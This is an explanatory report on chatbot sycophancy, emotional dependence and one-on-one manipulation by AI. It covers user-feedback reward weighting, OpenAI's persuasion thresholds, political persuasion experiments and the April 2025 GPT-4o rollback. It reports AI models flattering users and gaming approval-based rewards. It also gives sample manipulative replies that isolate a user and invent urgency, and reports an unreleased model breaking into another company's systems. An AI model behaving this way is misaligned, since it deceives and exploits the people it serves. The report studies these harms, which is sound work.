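# Chatbot sycophancy and companion harms as evidence of one-on-one manipulation by AI

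## What sycophancy, manipulation and a training halt mean

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the truth or the user's interests warrant. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made one of its models flatter users excessively. Families have since alleged in court that chatbots contributed to deaths and delusions, and lawsuits from 2026 seek court orders restricting how OpenAI develops its models. The common suspicion in these cases is that companies end up with chatbots that manipulate people one at a time because the training is based partly on what users like.

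### One rash decision and three replies

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will quit her job the next morning and put all her savings into a candle shop. Her sister thinks the plan is mad. The woman asks the chatbot to tell her she is right.

An honest reply might be, "It could work, but you haven't mentioned rent, or how long the money lasts without a salary. Could you sell at a market for a few months before you resign? What worries your sister?" A sycophantic reply might be, "You're right, and most people never find this kind of courage. Your instincts are obviously good. Go for it." A manipulative reply might be, "Your sister has never believed in you. I do. Don't ring her tonight. Stay and plan it with me. If you wait until next week, you'll lose your nerve for good."

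Persuasion, the broadest term used here, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. The honest reply is also an attempt to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), calls the fair kind rational persuasion. It offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny.

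Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example by deception or by playing on a weakness. This wording follows the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which Robert Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The third reply fits this definition in several ways. It sets the woman against the one person who objects, asserts something about the sister that the chatbot cannot know, and invents a deadline. Akbulut and colleagues searched their transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including maligning others and false urgency.

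Many definitions also require the influence to be hidden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Noggle's counterexamples are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices. The woman might see that the chatbot is pressing her to stay, and stay anyway. So manipulation is often hidden, but it probably doesn't have to be.

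Sycophancy is hard to define because kindness resembles it. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope. The reply shifts towards that cue. The shift weakens what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by omitting a correction or leaving a premise unexamined. The second reply meets all three conditions because the woman asked for agreement, and the reply gave it and dropped the question of rent. A warm reply that still mentioned the rent would not count as sycophancy.

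Their test does not require a false statement, unlike an older, popular definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes to Sharma and colleagues: favouring answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The older definition works for arithmetic but badly for advice, where the candle shop may succeed after all. A weakness of the newer test is that somebody must judge what a good answer would have included, and Li and colleagues have so far tried it only in a pilot of 48 items. Experts still disagree about whether many behaviours count as sycophancy, though *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that unwarranted praise is among those they most consistently recognise.

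A sycophantic reply is sometimes also manipulative. Flattery can play on a wish for approval, and that may be enough to meet Rudinow's definition. But the sycophantic reply goes along with what the woman was already inclined to do, while the manipulative one steers her, without her asking, away from her sister and into a longer conversation. The distinction is hardest to draw when flattery itself keeps a person talking and the company gains from the talk.

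Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that distresses the user or displaces other relationships. The term describes the user's condition rather than any single reply, so a user who came back every night, stopped ringing her sister and panicked when the service went down would be dependent even if each reply was harmless taken alone. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary emotional reliance, which they do not regard as a problem, from overreliance, which is compulsive, exclusive or erodes a person's autonomy. They distinguish both from actual harm. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, apps that offer companion chatbots, which people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of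 the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. The volunteers were not a random sample, so neither figure is a rate for users at large, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat signs of dependence as proof of harm.

The third reply also uses the sister, whom the chatbot knows about only because the woman mentioned her. This is individualized manipulation, meaning manipulation of one person in conversation, adapted to what that person reveals. Mass persuasion, by contrast, is the use of AI to shift the opinions of large populations, chiefly in politics. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why conversation might suit individualized manipulation. A social media feed chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the objection a user has just raised, ask a question that draws out more, and, where memory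 is switched on, use the answer in later conversations. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how harm could build up over many acceptable replies, and does not claim to have measured it.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The words "I do" in the third reply are not evidence that the program has a belief or a plan, though calling the reply manipulative may seem to credit it with a motive. People readily attribute such motives to computer programs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users read more understanding and empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify.

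Noggle illustrates the difficulty with an algorithm that tries out notifications and screen designs and keeps whichever ones raise some target, such as time on the platform. If it settles on the same tricks a human manipulator would have picked, although nobody picked them, is it manipulating users?

One answer is that manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm does not manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best argument for this view, though it does not settle the question. A system in training tries actions partly at random, so it might produce a covert and harmful message once and never repeat it. A definition that left out intent would count that accident as manipulation. People who require intent can still blame a company that set out to exploit its users, but they cannot say that the chatbot manipulated anyone.

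The other answer is that it is enough that training optimized the system to produce the influence. Noggle cites a human example that lends this some support, the philosopher Kate Manne's case of Joan, who showers gifts on relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. If Joan is manipulating them, manipulation does not require a conscious plan. On this view, the relevant evidence is a training incentive, which Carroll and colleagues say exists when a behaviour raises the reward a system receives during training. They also warn that the system may not learn the behaviour despite the incentive, because there was too little data or the training was too short. Anyone who takes this view therefore has to show both that training rewarded the influence and that the finished model reliably exerts it.

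There are positions in between. Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence gives the other person reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the designers intended, or at whether they could have foreseen the harm, as the law of negligence does. Carroll and colleagues propose a thin notion of intent, under which a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that there is no agreed way to measure it.

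The optimization answer is more useful for a question about training because it concerns something developers can inspect and change. Its drawback is that people in a courtroom will tend to hear "manipulation" as an accusation of bad will, which this sense of the word does not imply.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot is trained in several stages, and sycophancy can enter at more than one of them. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, so it can continue almost any text, including a scam letter. Carroll and colleagues point out that novels and web pages contain much manipulation, which a model can learn to imitate and developers struggle to filter out.

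Developers next fine-tune the model on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, that the new model learns to imitate.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. User-feedback training is reinforcement learning in which part of the reward signal comes from users' ratings or behaviour, such as pressing a thumbs-up button.

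The weights matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, the honest reply about the candle shop scores 0.9 for soundness and 0.4 for user approval, and the sycophantic reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If soundness carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the honest reply wins, 0.80 to 0.58. If soundness carries 40% and approval 60%, the sycophantic reply wins, 0.74 to 0.60. The order flips once approval has more than about 44% of the weight, so developers can end up rewarding flattery without intending to. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a system whose training rewards human approval, without other constraints, probably has an incentive to win that approval by any means available, including manipulation.

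What such training can reward also depends on the period its feedback covers. A thumbs-up rates one answer, so it can favour flattery directly. Dependence takes weeks to develop, so a score for a single answer does not capture it, but a measure of how often people returned over a month could. Release decisions could also favour dependence. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If a company keeps the versions that people use most, it selects for whatever brings them back, even when no reward signal in training measured it. Carroll and colleagues raised the same worry about recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning might push towards long-term manipulation. This mechanism is plausible for chatbots, but it takes evidence to show whether it operates.

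### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when pushed, while its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. The two are easy to confuse in reports of experiments, and the Google DeepMind study shows both the difference and how hard it is to measure.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and had them consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They had a language model search the policy conversations for manipulative cues, and it found at least one such cue in 30.3% of replies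 with the manipulative instruction and 8.8% without it.

The higher figure measures capability. The lower one is closer to measuring propensity, but a chatbot in ordinary use has no instruction to win a stranger over to one side of an argument. More manipulative cues did not mean more success in changing beliefs. On public policy, both versions of the model changed participants' beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On health, the model with only the hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening a belief. The number of manipulative phrases a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how many people's beliefs it will change, though the phrases may still show disrespect for the people it addresses.

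### What a halt would stop

Proposals to stop AI development often rest on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability, such as political persuasion, at which a developer or regulator says safeguards or a halt must follow. Sycophancy fits this scheme badly because telling a user that her instincts are good takes no unusual ability. A model that does this constantly could still pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

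A conditional training halt is a rule that stops further training when a stated condition is met and lets it resume only when another is met. Both conditions need to be spelled out, because without the second the rule is a ban or a pause of unknown length. A rule might, for example, stop training when a model under test makes more than a set share of volunteers dependent on it, and let training resume when outside evaluators find that a revised method brings the share back down.

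"Halt" can also mean any of three things. A developer can stop training models with more computing power and data than the present ones. Today's chatbot would keep running, and the woman with the candle shop would get the same reply tomorrow. A developer can instead give up a particular training practice, such as using thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal, and go on building larger models. Or a company can withdraw a product, as OpenAI did when it replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. This protects users immediately but doesn't require any change in how the next model is trained.

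The kind of halt the harms call for, if any, depends on their cause. A halt to scaling would make sense if larger models manipulated people more than smaller ones, in ways that developers could not correct as they went. If rewarding models for user approval causes the harm at any size, it would make sense to stop that practice instead. If the problem is limited to one version, or to one product for lonely teenagers, withdrawing it may be enough. In some cases, a halt might not address the cause at all. Someone who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it because they were already isolated, and Li, Jiang and Liu observe that the order of events alone does not establish which.

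## Political persuasion as a reason to stop developing a model

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule to stop developing any model that became too good at changing people's minds. The rule appeared in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks and responds to any it finds. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework. Since then, researchers have measured political persuasion by chatbots far more thoroughly, and Google DeepMind and the European Union have introduced their own provisions on manipulation.

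### The rule of December 2023

The first version tracked four abilities: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, acting autonomously, and persuasion. Each had four levels, from "low" to "critical".

OpenAI graded persuasion by the human work that a model could replace. A good doorstep conversation or a polished podcast takes people a lot of effort, and a model that matched it would need almost none. At "medium", the model persuades about as well as an ordinary op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At "high", it matches "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI did not define that phrase, but said such a model could dramatically affect elections. At "critical", it can "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that runs against that person's interests. OpenAI called this a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets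 and interfering with democracy.

OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. If a model reached "critical" in any category, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to stop making the model more capable until it found safeguards that brought the score back down. Work on making the model safer could continue.

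OpenAI's rule was also weaker than it sounds, because it used the score after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore satisfy it by adding safeguards instead of stopping for long. The company's leadership made the decision, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and a pause as a last resort.

The rule probably wouldn't have caught a chatbot that flatters people, since flattery mostly confirms what a person already wants to do and would score low on a test of persuasion. The manipulative reply about the candle shop is closer to what OpenAI had in mind, since the "medium" level covered scams as well as one-to-one conversations. But to reach "critical", a model had to be able to persuade "almost anyone". A chatbot that drew one user in a thousand into a ruinous dependence and left the rest much as they were would not come near that level. The scale graded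 a model's power over people in general, which is a poor guide to harm among a vulnerable few.

### Why OpenAI took persuasion out

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Nine days later, the company began rolling out the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it flattered users. The update would probably have passed under the old persuasion category too, although the timing looks bad.

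Under version 2, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
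- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure would prevent or repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met all five criteria. OpenAI kept the halt rule for these areas and worded it more bluntly than before. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

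OpenAI briefly explained why it dropped persuasion in its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that the risks did not fit the criteria, without saying which ones they failed, and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for marking where content came from. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the written rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. This promise is the closest the document comes to addressing lonely or dependent users, and OpenAI attached no threshold to it.

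There is a reasonable case for the removal. Political persuasion usually fails the fifth criterion, because opponents can respond and voters can change their minds again. It arguably failed the second as well, since nobody had a test for a "country-wide change agent". An influence campaign also depends on accounts, money and an audience, which a company can look for after it releases a model but cannot observe in a laboratory beforehand.

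The case against OpenAI's argument concerns the top level of the old scale. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that much of the problem needs a response from society. But he argues that, even with warning, society could not cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and that a company ought to be tracking such a danger long before it arrives. He also put OpenAI's argument to the company's o3 model, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

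That last suggestion is hard to answer. Version 2 created research categories for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there, and it could have done the same with persuasion. Mowshowitz seems right about the "critical" level, because a model that could reliably talk the staff of a bank or a power station into anything might do severe and sudden damage. His argument is weaker if the worry is ordinary campaigning. OpenAI removed both concerns at once, and none of its replacement policies specifies a point at which training stops.

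Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal. It also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected instead that under version 2 the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

### The halt rule in use

OpenAI applied the surviving rule in August 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level, so it slowed development as the framework required. It also did so because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

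*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued in more secure surroundings, so the halt was partial, and OpenAI itself decided when each piece of work could resume. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first OpenAI had given to any model.

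A capability threshold can therefore interrupt training at a leading developer, even when the interruption sets the developer back. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not said when the largest run would resume. Persuasion played no part in the interruption. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework again, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security. No third version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 2's treatment of persuasion still applies.

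### What the political experiments measured

Two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute provide the best evidence on whether any model would have reached the levels that mattered if OpenAI had kept the category.

The first study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. When instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by an average of 8.34 percentage points.

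A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with the larger GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The researchers then varied the models' training and instructions to find out what made one more persuasive than another.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training, all models pooled | 1.59 |
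| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against the plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025, against GPT-4o as of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The reward model in the fourth row is a program that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the program selected one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

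The last row compares two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size but that differed in post-training, the stages after pre-training. The gain was larger than the 3.19 points they would expect from a hundred times more computing power. A ban on building bigger models would therefore not have prevented the most effective methods, and anyone with a small model and enough transcripts could still have used them.

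Most of these methods seem to work by adding more checkable claims to the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions, or 75% among the commercial models alone. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product, since explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

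Studies of actual voters have had similar results. According to Akbulut and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human-AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

The newer experiments have fewer participants but are a harder test for the chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and randomly chosen online workers by 8.2.

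Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

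The results on political persuasion are hard to apply to sycophancy or emotional dependence. The chatbots had instructions to rely on information, and the amount of information seems to have mattered most. A companion chatbot that tells a lonely man it missed him needs hardly any facts. If that sort of message changes what he does, it presumably works in a different way, and a political persuasion score is a poor predictor of its effect.

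The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

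On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these chatbots are clearly past "medium", since they are much more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. Whether they reach "high" depends on what counts as a country-wide change agent. They are nowhere near "critical", which requires the ability to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders. That is impressive, but more than half were not persuaded, and changing one's view of a policy is a much smaller step than acting against one's own interests. On this evidence, the old rule might have delayed a release, but it would not have stopped development.

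### Why the small gain from personal data settles little

The 0.43-point figure for personalization is the most likely to mislead, because it seems to show that adapting to the individual hardly matters and that individualized manipulation is therefore a minor worry.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing a chatbot's replies. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with such opinions and with nine personal facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave all of this information to the reward model that chose the replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any experiment. This is good evidence against the common fear that a campaign could make its chatbots much more persuasive by feeding them a database of voters.

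But the comparison group was also talking to a chatbot that read every message they typed. If a participant mentioned that her mother was waiting for an operation, either chatbot could use it in the next reply. The 0.43 points measure what a file adds when the model has it before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting during the conversation, which both groups got. The manipulative reply about the candle shop required only the woman's mention of her sister, not a file.

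A nine-minute conversation with a stranger differs from six months of nightly conversations with a chatbot that remembers the user. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, while messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Repeated conversations might renew an effect before it fades, or weaken it as people get used to a chatbot's habits. It is impossible to tell which from experiments built on single conversations.

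The outcome measure was also narrow, because a participant's agreement with a statement about housing policy doesn't show whether she has begun to trust the chatbot over her friends.

Research on other kinds of personalization gives mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers use "personalization" to mean different things, from using demographic facts to using a person's initial preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether a chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. This access did not affect users' social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think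 of AI as conscious.

None of this shows that influence built up over months is large. People who fear such influence need separate evidence for it, but the 0.43-point figure is not evidence that it is small.

### The thresholds that remain

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, its term for a level of ability that serves as a warning (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company tied the level to expected harm "at severe scale". One user's ruined savings would not meet that description, but a great many such cases might if the company counted them together.

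DeepMind's own experiments measure manipulation of single users, though mainly as a way to gauge larger harms. The company based the manipulation results it published for Gemini 3 Pro on methods from Akbulut and colleagues. These researchers kept the possible harms small, such as a bonus put into the wrong fund, partly because real harm to volunteers would have been unethical. They also reasoned that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. They consider manipulation wrong in itself, whether or not it works, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. By that reasoning, manipulating even one user is wrong, but a threshold set at severe scale excludes most such manipulation.

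Their results show how hard it would be to set such a threshold well. In the investment task, but not the public policy one, instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs more often than a hidden goal alone did. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model could therefore pass in one country or on one subject and fail in another. Each participant also had only one conversation, so dependence had no time to develop.

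The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the Code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act separately bans some manipulative practices.

OpenAI sets out its reading of that duty in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. This document covers manipulation, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer does. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

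A teenager who grows dependent on a chatbot is not the target of a coordinated campaign, and deaths that follow separate conversations are hard to describe as a single incident. OpenAI says its definitions include the examples and figures it gives, so a regulator could argue that the definitions also cover other cases. But even a broader reading would trigger nothing, because OpenAI set no tiers of ability for manipulation, although it set three each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control over a model. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. That argument is sensible for influence operations, which show up as patterns across many accounts. It could also hold for dependence if the company monitors for it, but nothing in OpenAI's examples suggests that it had dependence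 in mind.

### Whether attention moved from crowds to individuals

The companies' formal thresholds gave more attention to the manipulation of individuals at the start than they did later. OpenAI's 2023 scale covered scams and one-to-one conversations, and its planned tests for persuasion included deception and social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving up access or secrets. The examples in its later governance framework are all campaigns aimed at the public. This differs from a common account of these years, in which people worried first about AI swaying elections and then, once the lawsuits began, about AI manipulating one person at a time.

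Carroll and colleagues were already writing in 2023 about AI systems that learn to manipulate their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without full awareness, a description that fits private conversations as well as elections.

Researchers now test persuasion on more than politics. Akbulut and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for dealing mainly with public policy, and added money and health. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) looked at shopping. When a chatbot tried to steer people towards sponsored products, about 61% of them chose one. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning people beforehand lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing lowered it to 40.7%. Disclosure therefore did little to protect people from this sort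 of selling, and concealment made it less effective, which is a problem for any rule that looks only for hidden influence.

Research on political persuasion has not declined as attention has widened, for the most part, to include chatbot sycophancy and companion harms. The 2026 contest between AI and human debaters and canvassers is among the most careful studies of AI persuasion so far. The wider attention appears in experiments and court cases. Among leading developers, only Google DeepMind has added a manipulation threshold since 2023, and that threshold depends on harm at a severe scale.

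## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is unusually well documented. The company published two explanations in one week, and both linked the model's sycophancy to the use of user feedback. Reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about ChatGPT's problems that year.

### Four days in April

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored its use over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

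*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users complained the chatbot called them geniuses. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that the update also endorsed harmful statements, and OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This behaviour would have put someone about to invest her savings in a candle shop at more risk than the user who was joking.

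Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place.

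### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second explanation, dated 2 May, was more technical and more careful.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, their ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory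 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's account suggests how several small changes could together tip the kind of balance shown in the candle-shop arithmetic. In another invented example, an honest answer scores 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.60 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.75. If approval carries a share *w* of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

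- honest answer: 0.80 − 0.20*w*
- flattering answer: 0.60 + 0.15*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57%. Suppose approval starts with 50% of the weight and three changes each add four percentage points. Any one change brings it to 54%, and the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.692 to 0.681, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. All three together bring it to 62%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.693 to 0.676.

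This example simplifies the real process. Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives the actual weights, and fresher data would not affect them as directly as it does here. The example only makes the diagnosis more plausible.

User ratings probably contributed to the update's sycophancy. OpenAI could inspect the training, which outsiders could not, and it had little to gain by blaming its own choices. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were blunter than the company, saying that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But the ratings are not a proven cause, because no one has published a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical one without the new signal. Other researchers have, however, trained chatbots on user approval under controlled conditions.

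It is also unclear how new the practice was. After reading OpenAI's second explanation, the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be training on the ratings for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI had described training its models on such ratings as part of its usual method. Perhaps the ratings had always had some influence and the April update gave them more.

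### Why the review let it through

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and these "offline evaluations" generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

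OpenAI also A/B tested several candidates in small trials with users. The one that did best, known internally as HH, became the April update. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is direct evidence that release decisions can favour whatever brings people back, though it covers only one release. People also return to a product because it is useful, as OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out. Counting returning users does not show whether they came back because the model was useful or because it flattered them.

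The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model. The company and its employees give different accounts of this check. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The reporters' sources said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too validating of users, and that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

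If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning rather than a vague unease. Either way, OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' judgement, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### The promises and what became of them

In its two explanations, OpenAI promised to:

- train its models away from sycophancy and test for it before releases
- treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch
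- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first in an "alpha" phase
- offer several default personalities
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
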